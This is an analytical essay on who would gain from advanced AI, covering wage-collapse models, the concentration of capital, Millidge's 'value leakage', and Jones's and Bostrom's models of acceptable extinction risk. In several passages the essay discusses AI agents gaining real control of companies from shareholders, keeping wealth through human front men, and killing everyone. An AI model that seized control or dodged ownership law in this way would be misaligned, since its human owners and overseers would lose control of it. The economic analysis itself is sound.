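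Laine concludes that whoever is rich when the machines take over will have a permanent advantage. In his best case, the world resembles a richer and more unequal Norway in which nothing changes. AI pays for everyone's comfort, as oil does in Norway, and people are important only because of something a relative did before the machines took over. In a worse case, trillionaires have almost unchecked power.

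But challengers could also hire cheap talent. A start-up that could rent a thousand excellent AI engineers for the price of ten would need less capital to take on an established company. Laine's conclusion holds best in industries where success depends on the quantity of computing power, because there the richer company can always run more copies of the AI.

He also argues that modern states treat their citizens well partly out of self-interest, since a strong economy needs educated and fairly free people. He and Luke Drago developed this argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays named after the "resource curse". The rulers of many oil states live off oil revenue rather than taxes on productive citizens, so they have little reason to pay for schools or listen to complaints. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to weaken the incentives of governments and companies in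 the same way. The mechanism is close to the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the comparison with oil suggests that an elite could still benefit, since oil has impoverished and silenced many populations while their ruling families lived in luxury.

Norway avoided the resource curse. It was a stable democracy long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it saves much of the income in a public fund. The effect of such wealth on a country therefore depends heavily on who controls its institutions when the money arrives. Laine wants people to secure the state's goodwill while their work still gives them leverage.

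### How machines can lower wages

All this assumes that machines will make wages collapse, which they have not done so far. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Trammell, a Stanford economist, and Patel, a podcast host, explains why, using hammers as an example. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so each extra hammer is worth less than the last, while hands become more valuable as hammers become plentiful. So when rich people save and invest more, they raise wages and lower the return on their own capital.

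The French economist Thomas Piketty argued the opposite in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He thought capital could already replace labour easily enough for the savings of the rich to widen income inequality without limit. Trammell and Patel think this was not true in the past, but that AI will make it true. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States. If machines could already replace workers so easily, growth should also have kept accelerating, but in the leading economies it has been roughly steady for centuries.

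In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. They assume that production consists of many tasks of differing complexity. People can do all of them, and machines can do those below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. In the model, wages adjust until everyone has work.

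A simple version shows how it works. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the number of machines and *L* the number of workers, and suppose that a machine and a worker are equally productive at any task both can do. If tasks are fairly strong complements (an elasticity of substitution of one half), output is

Y = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L)

This holds as long as there are enough machines to cover every task that machines can do, which means K/L is at least a/(1 − a). If there are fewer, some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and output is K + L. Each worker earns what one extra worker would add to output. The figures below are invented, but the results follow from the formula.

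| Tasks machines can do | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 67% |
| 50% | 20 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 95% |
| 90% | 20 | 19.8 | 3.9 | 20% |
| 99% | 20 | 21 | 1 | 5% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 926 | 86 | 9% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1 | 0.1% |

The second row shows the hammer example. The owners have ten times as many machines as before, but their combined income falls from about 0.9 to 0.2 per worker because machines are plentiful and tasks that only people can do are scarce. In the third row, machines do most of the work and the workers' share has fallen sharply, but their wage has risen slightly. In the fourth, tasks have been automated faster than machines have been built. Displaced workers crowd into tasks that machines also do, and their wage falls to little more than half its original level, while output is nearly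 eight times higher.

The last two rows differ only in the final 1 per cent of tasks. While people are still needed for those tasks, the abundance of machines makes human work extremely valuable. Once machines can do them too, a worker earns what a machine earns for the same job, however rich the economy becomes. The owners' income per worker is then 1,000, more than a thousand times what it was in the first row.

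Korinek and Suh reach the same conclusion more generally. Wages may rise forever if tasks can be unlimitedly complex and enough of them are very complex, because people will always have work left to do. But if complexity has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment, and a shortage of something nobody can manufacture, such as land, can worsen the fall.

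Workers' share of income therefore depends heavily on how much people still spend on human work. Trammell and Patel argue that labour's share can vanish even if machines don't do every job. It is enough that customers accept a machine-made alternative to each thing people make, so that they don't shift most of their spending to the human version as the machine-made one gets cheaper. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, is more hopeful about people who make content for other people. He allows that this might be wishful thinking, and that if he is doomed, "probably everyone else is too". Very rich owners may well pay for human singers, athletes and companions. If they spent a tenth of their income this way, workers' share would be a hundred times larger than in the last row of the table.

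A worker with a tiny share could still earn a good wage. Trammell and Patel say in a later note that wages might be very high in absolute terms even under full automation. In the model, a worker's pay stops keeping up with the economy, but whether she can afford to live depends on how cheap food, housing and energy become.

### Who would own the machines

If nearly all income goes to capital, who is rich depends on who owns the capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income went to capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would therefore rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South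 Africa in 2014.

But people don't hold the same mix of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, typically their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or energy. Most of its value doesn't come from the land either, since the price of a median American home would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Company shares are likely to gain much more. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares held by households, and the bottom half own 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel think income inequality might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone had the same tax rate, saving rate and rate of return from then on.

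They expect it to rise, because rich people save more and earn better returns. Some of the fastest-growing companies stay private for years, during which only founders, early employees and large investors can own part of them. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Trammell and Patel attribute this increase to secret technology and other intangible assets, which only large investors can pay experts to assess.

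This elite would also shrink over time. The eventual owners of nearly everything would be those who started out richest, saved most, and took the right amount of risk. Trammell and Patel judge the right amount of risk by the Kelly rule, a formula for choosing investments to maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth. The wealth of an investor who takes less risk than the rule recommends grows too slowly, and an investor who takes much more eventually goes broke. If everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, the people who approximately follow the rule will almost certainly own almost everything after a long enough period. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back, so rich parents would put their money in trusts to stop their children from spending it.

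Poor countries could also stop catching up with rich ones. They have been catching up by importing modern equipment for their underused workers to operate. If workers no longer matter to production, each country's income would depend on the capital it starts with. Natural resources would help only a little at first, because they account for about 5 per cent of world income.

The economist Brian Albrecht replied in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right* (2026), singling out the claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is then essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He complained that the discussion ran together separate questions, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax. Separating them weakens the argument somewhat, because while the collapse of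 wages follows from what machines can do, the gap among owners widens endlessly only if differences in saving and investment returns persist. AI might reduce those differences by giving small savers excellent advice and cheap ways to pool their money. Trammell and Patel acknowledge this possibility but doubt that the gap would close completely.

### Why the old owners' share might shrink

Laine expects the ranking of owners to stop changing, and Trammell and Patel expect the richest owners to get further ahead of the rest. Beren Millidge expects present owners as a class to lose their dominance of the economy, even if humans begin the Singularity owning all the capital and everyone respects the law. He got the idea from the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost its dominance. He gives five reasons that could happen again.

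The valuable kinds of capital would change. Land was the main form of wealth until factories and railways earned far more. The best assets of an AI economy might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet, and today's owners of capital would not necessarily own them.

Investors cannot fully diversify by buying an index fund, because it holds companies that are already large and listed, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones. Nobody can buy a share of every start-up. Founders of the fastest-growing firms may not want outside money either, because a firm that finds an easy new source of profit can pay for its own expansion. Many early websites did this, but AI companies have raised enormous sums from outsiders to pay for chips and data centres. The difficulty of indexing is a serious problem for someone with a pension, but much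 less so for a billionaire, because the very rich are best placed to get into private deals.

Millidge's third reason is value leakage, the part of new wealth that goes to newcomers. Under feudalism, a landlord knew roughly what each field produced, so he could set a rent that took nearly all the surplus. Suppose a field yields £100 more than the tenant needs to live, and the landlord charges £95. Then someone wants to build a factory there that would earn £1,000. The landlord knows farming but not manufacturing, so he asks for £150, and the manufacturer keeps £850. To capture everything, the owner of a scarce resource would have to know what it was worth to each user and charge each a different price. That knowledge is hardest to get during rapid change, when the most money is at stake.

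The fourth reason is that leaks compound. If a fraction *L* of all wealth passes to newcomers in each round of growth, the old owners' share after *n* rounds is (1 − *L*)ⁿ. Their share halves in about 69 rounds if the leak is 1 per cent, and falls below 1 per cent after seven rounds if the leak is 50 per cent. Millidge guesses that established owners keep less than half of the value created, both in the Industrial Revolution and today. Faster growth would also shorten each round, so a change that once took two centuries might take a couple of decades.

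The owners' wealth can rise even as their share of the economy falls. If they lose a fraction L of their share in each round and the economy grows by a factor *g*, their wealth is multiplied by (1 − L)*g*, so they get richer whenever this is more than 1. Suppose they lose half their share each round and the economy triples. After seven rounds they have 0.8 per cent of the economy and 17 times their original fortune. If the economy grew by only 50 per cent each round, they would have about 13 per cent of their original fortune.

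This formula probably overstates how fast dilution would be, because it gives newcomers a share of what the owners already had. If only *new* wealth leaks, and the economy doubles each round, the old owners' share falls by a fraction L/2 per round. A 1 per cent leak would then need 138 doublings to halve their share, by which time the economy would be about 10⁴¹ times its original size. Small leaks would therefore hardly matter, but large ones still would. If half of all new wealth went to newcomers, the old owners would have less than 1 per cent of the economy after 17 doublings, though they would be nearly a thousand times richer than at the start.

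Millidge's last reason is that owning a company gives an investor little control over it. Managers know and care far more about the business than someone who owns a small share of five hundred firms. Economists measure what owners lose in such cases as "agency rents", a concept that Tom Davidson helped to bring into the debate about AI in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*. AI managers would be smarter and faster than the shareholders and would work in industries that the shareholders barely understood, so they might gain real control of companies well before they gained ownership.

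Millidge thinks humans with substantial capital who invested it well would probably see their fortunes grow rapidly, and that almost everyone might live far better than today while the human share of the economy shrank towards zero. The change could take decades or centuries. He expects human political power to outlast human economic power, with welfare states passing on some of the surplus. His argument therefore supports the no-winner view if "good for the elite" means keeping power, but it gives the elite little reason to fear for their comfort except in the very long run. He thinks human survival would then depend on how fiercely AIs competed with one another and whether they wanted the same resources as people.

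### Who the newcomers would be

In the Industrial Revolution, wealth spread to manufacturers, merchants and some of their workers. In Millidge's account, the newcomers to wealth are mainly AI agents that earn and keep their own money. But courts don't let machines own property today. If an AI that somebody owned founded a successful company, the profits would go to its owner. Trammell and Patel therefore expect new fortunes to stop displacing old ones "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down".

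In the comments under their essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected that it omitted the most likely outcome. He cited Millidge and predicted that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero because AIs would have better information. But better information alone doesn't remove the legal obstacle to AI ownership. An AI could get around the law by using a human front man or a company with no effective human owner, or governments could grant AIs property rights. An AI could also leave the title with humans and spend the money as it liked.

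Millidge admits that companies have little direct reason to build AIs that work for themselves, since an AI that does what its buyer wants is more useful. He expects independent AIs to come from mistakes, malicious people or a slow increase in autonomy. He proposes keeping AIs from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves without human oversight. If governments managed that, most of the leakage would go to other humans, and there would still be an elite, though its members would change.

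One reader replied to Millidge that humans would probably keep most of the capital if they could build AIs that were loyal and as capable as disloyal ones, as long as nobody resorted to violence. Owners would then have no trouble with their managers and no disadvantage in information. The reader compared this to an Industrial Revolution in which aristocrats held some percentage of the capital and the same percentage of all industrialists and workers were devoted to enriching them.

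This reply is strong, and it applies to more than the managers. A loyal AI could also spot new kinds of capital, negotiate with start-ups and work out what a factory site was worth to its buyer. But it would help some owners more than others. A founder who controls a company can have its AI take orders from her, while a shareholder with a millionth of the company can't, and the founder's AI may help her take money from the small shareholders. Without reliable alignment, even the founder is in the position of Millidge's investors. How much of the economy present owners keep therefore depends largely on whether the technical problem of alignment is solved, which wealth can help with but can't guarantee.

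### Reasons a plutocracy might not last

If loyal AIs did protect their owners, the result could be the permanent aristocracy that Laine fears. In January 2025, Scott Alexander replied to Laine in the Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He gave eight reasons why such an aristocracy might not form or might not matter, and warned that the discussion would quickly turn into science fiction.

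Two of the eight involve the AI itself. It might kill everyone, including the rich. Or it might be benevolent and powerful enough to level out human inequalities, perhaps after letting the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two. Alexander wasn't optimistic about the second outcome, because AI companies would rather have an AI obey them than follow its own conscience, and governments would rather have it obey the government.

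He thought it fairly likely that governments would intervene. Voters who reject wealth taxes now, when the economy needs investors, might be willing to tax "immortal unemployed plutocrats". A tax that kept the return on capital below the growth rate of the economy would gradually reduce every old fortune's share. Such a tax is deliberate value leakage, and the same arithmetic applies. If fortunes and the economy would both grow by 30 per cent a year without the tax, and the state took 2 per cent of each fortune annually, the rich would lose half their share of the economy in about 34 years. Their wealth would still grow by 27 per cent a year.

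Fortunes have also shrunk because families divided them among children. Artificial wombs and robot nannies might let a tycoon have thousands of children, but Alexander doubted that this would matter much, since only some plutocrats would split their wealth.

Most of his other reasons concern whether inequality would still hurt anyone. Earth has about 3,000 billionaires and the galaxy has about 400 billion stars, so a plutocrat who ruled a planet would need people to live there and might have to attract them with good conditions. Goods might become so abundant that money bought little except status symbols, such as old paintings or land on Earth. People might move into virtual worlds where each could be the richest person around. These are reasons to mind a plutocracy less, but the plutocrats would remain in power, and their subjects might still object to having no way to vote them out.

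The remaining reason is that the largest gap might be between generations. Alexander imagined a basic income of $50,000 and returns of a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who invested half her basic income would have $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent everything would still have $50,000. Anyone alive at the start would be far richer than people born afterwards. If he is right, the aristocracy would include about eight billion people, far more than the small elite Laine has in mind. This outcome would require governments to pay the basic income from the beginning and let small savers earn the same returns as large ones, which Trammell and Patel doubt.

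### How little it would take to make everyone rich

Laine calculated how small a gift might be enough. If American billionaires gave 1 per cent of their wealth to people in other countries, their fortunes would have to double 16 times, or grow roughly 70,000-fold, before that 1 per cent could provide the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would take about 375 years at 3 per cent growth a year, or eight years if fortunes doubled every six months.

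The calculation measures wealth by its power to meet human needs, and that measure could be wrong. An economy might produce 70,000 times as many computer chips without producing much more housing near anyone's family. If machines and people competed for land and energy, the prices of both could rise along with output. The donors would also have to keep caring about strangers who could do nothing for them, while much else about their lives and beliefs changed. Still, ending poverty would cost so little that a few generous billionaires could do it even if the rest gave nothing, so any poverty that remained would be a result of politics or indifference.

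A member of the elite whose fortune has grown 70,000-fold would not notice giving up 1 per cent of it, and doing so might prevent a revolt. Even a much higher tax would hardly threaten her standard of living, though she could object that it threatened her position.

Companies could also promise in advance to share their profits. OpenAI once capped its early investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, with any further profit going to its non-profit parent. Alexander called this about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, but worried about OpenAI's plan to abandon the cap. In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that replaced the cap with ordinary shares and left the non-profit with about a quarter of the company. In a Singularity, that stake could pay for a great deal if the foundation chose to spend it on the public. But under the cap, the non-profit would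 have received nearly all of an astronomical profit rather than about a quarter.

Trammell and Patel think taxes would be easier to justify after full automation, since the state would no longer need to reward hard work and enterprise. But a progressive tax on capital would slow growth, because growth would depend directly on how much people saved. In a note added in January 2026, they say a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would avoid this. Such a tax falls equally on money spent now and later, so it doesn't discourage saving. It would even out what people could spend but leave ownership, and the power that goes with it, in very few hands.

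The greater difficulty is that capital can move abroad. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, she can leave her existing machines where they are and put all her new investment in the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at a 5 per cent return, or in less than a year at a 100 per cent return. Robot factories wouldn't need a skilled local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to sea or into space. Large countries can now pressure tax havens, as the United States did when it broke Swiss banking secrecy in 2010. But a haven that attracted most of the world's robots might soon be rich and well armed enough to resist.

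Ordinary people would need some leverage to make any government tax its richest residents. Trammell and Patel suggest that people no longer needed for production might still have power because they could cause destruction. Their critic from *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that engineered diseases threaten people much more than a state run by machines, and that a dangerous population would give such a state a reason to want fewer people. He is right that this is a terrible foundation for a welfare system. Elections are a better foundation while they last, and Trammell and Patel see no technical reason why they must end when people stop working.

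Moving to a tax haven is also risky for the rich, because an owner who puts everything in one country depends entirely on its rulers. They may welcome her while they are competing for capital, but if their economy outgrows all the others, she will have nowhere else to go when they raise taxes.

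## Whether the gamble is worth taking for someone already rich

Many AI researchers think a Singularity could kill everyone, including the people it made richer. A self-interested billionaire therefore has to weigh what it might add to her life against the risk that it would kill her. She already has nearly everything money can buy, so whether she should gamble depends on what else she wants.

### What more money is worth

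Economists compare risky choices by expected utility. They give each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it would be for the person. For each choice, they multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results. The choice with the highest total is the best. Utility normally rises with consumption, but more and more slowly. For example, a second house is worth less to its owner than the first.

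The following example is illustrative. Let c be a person's consumption, with the average American at c = 1, and suppose that the utility of a year of life is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

and that death counts as 0. The average person gets 6 a year, someone who consumes 1,000 times as much gets 6.999, and nobody can get more than 7. Now suppose that a Singularity would kill everyone with probability p and otherwise give the survivors unlimited consumption. The average person should accept if (1 − p) × 7 is more than 6, which means a risk below 1/7, or about 14 per cent. The rich person needs (1 − p) × 7 to be more than 6.999, so she should refuse any risk above about 0.014 per cent, or one in 7,000.

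Her answer is very different if survivors also live twice as long. Success would then be worth 14 to her, against 6.999 now, so she could accept a risk of about 50 per cent. Even if she lost her fortune and had only an average income for the doubled lifespan, success would be worth 2 × 6 = 12, and she could accept a risk of 42 per cent. On these numbers, the loss of property that Borretti predicts would matter much less to her than the Singularity's effect on medicine.

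The answer also depends on the shape of the utility curve. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. With u(c) = 6 + ln c, the average person still gets 6, but unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain death, for rich and poor alike. A large but limited gain in consumption would justify less risk.

| What survivors would get | Utility | Highest acceptable risk: average person | Highest acceptable risk: 1,000 times richer |
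|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited consumption | 7 − 1/c | 14% | 0.014% |
| Unlimited consumption, twice the lifespan | 7 − 1/c | 57% | 50% |
| Average consumption, twice the lifespan | 7 − 1/c | 50% | 42% |
| 1,000 times their present consumption | 6 + ln c | 54% | 35% |
| Unlimited consumption | 6 + ln c | Anything below 100% | Anything below 100% |

### Jones's cut-off risks

The Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out such limits in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which the *American Economic Review: Insights* published the following year. He started from the value that American policymakers put on a life, around $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years. That makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or roughly six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes annually. His utility functions have the form

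u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and ū is a constant that he chose to make a year of life worth six years' consumption. Setting γ to 2 gives exactly 7 − 1/c, and he uses the logarithm when γ is 1.

In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk is therefore ten, and society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth more than ten years' consumption. A year of life is initially worth six years' consumption, and this value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and benefit less from further gains. With logarithmic utility, it reaches ten only when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and involves a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption falls faster (γ = 2),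 society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the accumulated risk is 4 per cent. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, society should never start, because the ratio is only five and a year of life is already worth six years' consumption.

Jones notes that rich people should be much less willing to take such gambles than poor people. If each person applied Jones's rule separately, anyone who consumed more than 55 times the average, about $2.2 million a year, would be past the stopping point before the AI was switched on. So even with logarithmic utility, a billionaire should refuse a gamble that an average person should keep taking for 40 years.

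His second model has a single risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die annually, for a life expectancy of 100. If AI brings infinite consumption immediately but leaves mortality unchanged, the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g/(d + m))

Here v is the value of a year of life (6), g is growth without AI (2 per cent), m is mortality (1 per cent) and d is the discount rate after allowing for births (1 per cent). With γ = 2, the limit is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1 per cent. The first factor is the one-seventh from the illustrative example, and the second halves it because people would have grown richer even without AI. With γ = 3, the limit is 2.6 per cent.

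If AI also halves mortality, the limit on acceptable extinction risk for γ = 2 rises to 30 per cent. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", so the benefit of longer life doesn't shrink as people get richer. Someone 1,000 times richer than average could accept a risk of only about 0.007 per cent without the medical gain, but about 25 per cent with it. The illustrative figure was 50 per cent because it ignored discounting. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for little more than a third of a year today.

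These figures for the rich depend on extending a curve that Jones fitted to the average American, and the curve gives strange results at both ends. With γ = 2, utility falls to zero at a seventh of average consumption, about $5,700 a year. Many millions of people live on less and plainly don't think they would be better off dead. At the other end, a woman who spends $40 million a year and has 40 years to live should be willing to pay about $10 million to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, roughly the risk of a few hours' driving. Rich people don't behave this way. In 2021 Jeff Bezos flew to the edge of space on his own company's rocket, which almost certainly carried more than a one-in-7,000 chance of death. Either extra money means more to such people than the curve implies, or they want things other than consumption and years of life.

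### Paying for safety

A rich person could also try to make the gamble safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates how much selfish people should spend to do this. His central case assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. In the March 2025 draft, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, with no weight on future generations. Across ten million simulations with other assumptions, the average is 8.1 per cent, although the best level is zero in a third of them.

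The central figure looks too high. Ten years of such spending would cost each person about $134,000, but it would reduce the risk only from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. If the initial risk were 10 per cent, the same proportional cut would be worth $330,000. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, so the general case for spending a lot still holds.

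A billionaire has more reason than most to want money spent on reducing the risk of extinction, since she values her life highly and would hardly notice the cost. But the spending would protect everyone no matter who paid, so she would prefer that others did.

Timing makes the gamble worse for someone already rich. In the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argued that the gains would come slowly because production depends on many steps, and the slowest ones limit the rest. Software is 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. Harm could come much faster, because the failure of a single step can be enough to cause it. A seventy-year-old investor could be exposed to most of the danger and die of old age before the new medicine arrived.

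### Bostrom's case for launching soon

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom focuses on longer life and considers only people alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligent medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

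That calculation gives a year in the thirtieth century the same weight as next year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, which Bostrom uses in several of his models, the limit falls to 44 per cent for someone whose quality of life wouldn't change, and is 72 per cent for someone whose life would become twice as good. A billionaire is closer to the first case, and Bostrom says comfortable, secure people should want a later launch than people who are old, sick or poor.

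He also observes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once, even with a small bonus for playing. This counts against the 50 per cent figure in the illustrative example, which depends on every extra year being equally valuable. Some of his models therefore give later years less weight.

Waiting could reduce the danger, so Bostrom also works out how long a delay would be best. Suppose the risk starts at p and falls at a rate r, and that the yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. Without discounting, the best delay is

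t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no delay if this is negative. Take an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year. Someone with 40 years left should want to wait about nine years, and someone with 60 years left nearly 13. Someone with eight years left should want to launch today. A billionaire's age may therefore matter more than her billions, and an elderly founder could rationally want a launch that would be reckless from her grandchildren's point of view.

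For many combinations of risk and safety progress, Bostrom favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, when researchers could test the actual system.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. In Bostrom's later model, an individual has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in each year of waiting. Humanity presumably has a far lower yearly chance of extinction without AI, so it can wait longer.

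The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacked Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* for leaving out future generations and most of what people prefer. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk, and finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Jan Kulveit objected in the paper's LessWrong comments that its surgery comparison ignores the patient's wishes, such as wanting the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, and that he wouldn't endorse it as the whole truth.

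These are strong objections to using the paper as a guide for governments, but weaker objections to using it as a guide for a selfish person, whose reasoning it comes close to describing. Even selfish people, though, usually care about something that outlives them. If the rich woman in the example valued humanity's survival as much as her own remaining life, the highest risk she could accept for unlimited wealth and a doubled lifespan would fall from 50 to 33 per cent.

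Other commenters pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death. Machines that could keep a person healthy for centuries could also hold her captive for that long, and a deposed ruler or a hated tycoon would be an obvious target. Any sizeable chance of that would lower all these limits. One commenter asked why Bostrom treated ordinary longevity research as a side issue, and another recommended cryonics, which means freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer delay. Rich people can most easily pay for both, so a billionaire who wants more years has alternatives that don't endanger anyone else.

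### Power, status and projects

None of these models includes the pleasure of winning. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an interview from a Stanford research institute, Jones said that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. The article quotes Sam Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime "there will be great companies". Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Dario Amodei more than money does. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might want to hurry.

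Power may not lose its appeal as quickly as consumption does. A founder who has no use for another house may still want to decide how a country is run, and a superintelligence that obeyed her would give her more control than any emperor has had. For her, the right comparison is between the power she has now and the power she might have afterwards, which could be none.

Status is different, because one person can rise in rank only if another falls. Suppose ten founders each believe they have an even chance of becoming the most important person in history. At most one can succeed, so their average chance is at most 10 per cent, but all ten would die if the technology killed everyone. The gamble may therefore look attractive to each founder and still be bad for them as a group. A Singularity that made everyone healthy and rich would also remove much of what now sets billionaires apart, so a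 billionaire who mainly cares about rank has good reason to prefer the present world.

One LessWrong commenter thought the powerful would want to keep feeling socially dominant, and compared being waited on in restaurants to making subjects say "Your Majesty". If so, some winners might deliberately keep other people poor or obedient, even though machines would do any useful work better. Everyone else would then have a reason to fear the elite, but the elite would also have a non-financial reason to gamble.

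Some ambitions can use almost unlimited resources. A person who wants to settle other planets might think that a million times the resources would be a million times as good, and by that measure she should accept a 99.9999 per cent risk of death. But extinction would leave nobody to settle anything, and the planets will still be there after a century of safety research. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom showed that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. She has a reason to rush only if she insists on seeing the settlement herself, and for that she needs a longer life.

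### Whether unlimited means would make a good life

A longer life is worth a large risk only if it would be good. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a "solved" world, in which technology can do every useful thing better than people can. Rich people already manage without jobs, but leisure would lose much of its purpose too, which is a harder problem. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill did the same for the body, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge into the brain. Robots might even bring up children better than their parents could.

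Bostrom thinks a great deal would be left for people to enjoy and do. They could feel far more intense pleasure and appreciate beauty and ideas more deeply. They could do things for their own sake, or set themselves goals as players do in a game. Machines also couldn't take over purposes that depend on who fulfils them. If a man has promised his dying mother that he will tend her garden himself, a robot can't keep the promise for him. Häggström suspects that most readers will still think "yuck" about such a future.

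In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams raised a serious objection to such a future. He discussed a character from a play by Karel Čapek who has lived to 342 by taking an elixir. She is bored, cold and indifferent, because everything that could matter to a person with her character has already happened to her. Williams thought an endless life would either leave her with nothing to care about or, as in Vinge's account of very long lives, change her so much that she had little reason to look forward to it.

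Technology might remove the feeling of boredom, but Williams would answer that the feeling was justified and that she would have just as little to live for without it. The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that many pleasures, such as music and good food, can be repeated for ever if they are spaced out. Williams's argument is a good reason to doubt that 1,400 years would be worth 35 times as much as 40. It gives little reason to doubt the value of the first extra century, which is all that the example of a doubled lifespan requires. A woman who eventually had enough could also stop the treatment, as Čapek's heroine does.

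The loss of importance is a more immediate problem for the people building AI. Much of a founder's satisfaction comes from making something that wouldn't have existed without her. In a solved world she could still set herself difficult tasks, but she would know that a machine could do each of them better in a moment. People still enjoy chess after decades of computers beating every human champion, but someone who wanted to cure cancer may not enjoy working on a cure that a machine could find faster. A billionaire could have a wonderful few centuries if she were happy to retire to her friends, her garden and her grandchildren, but people who run AI companies seldom are.

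## What happened to earlier elites

Beren Millidge bases his prediction about present owners of capital on the fate of the landed aristocracy. Within 100 to 200 years of the start of the Industrial Revolution, the aristocracy was at best a minor force, even in countries where nobody took its property by violence. It had seemed well placed to own the new economy, because it controlled the government and most of the capital at the start, and factories, canals and railways needed huge investments. The usual reply is that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, so the same history would be a reason to own capital when the machines arrive.

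Millidge is talking about a class's share of the economy and his critics about how its descendants live, so the two views are compatible. Both are largely right about Britain and Sweden.

### Landowners in industrial Britain and Sweden

British landowners kept their wealth long after industrialization began. In the 1870s, a century after James Watt began selling steam engines, some 7,000 people still owned about four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that until about 1880 more than half of the country's richest men were landowners. Industry had made many of them richer. They collected royalties on the coal under their estates, sold land to railway companies, and profited as towns spread across their fields. In 1761 the Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal to carry coal from his own mines towards Manchester. The Grosvenor family built Mayfair and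 Belgravia on fields west of London that it had gained through a marriage in 1677.

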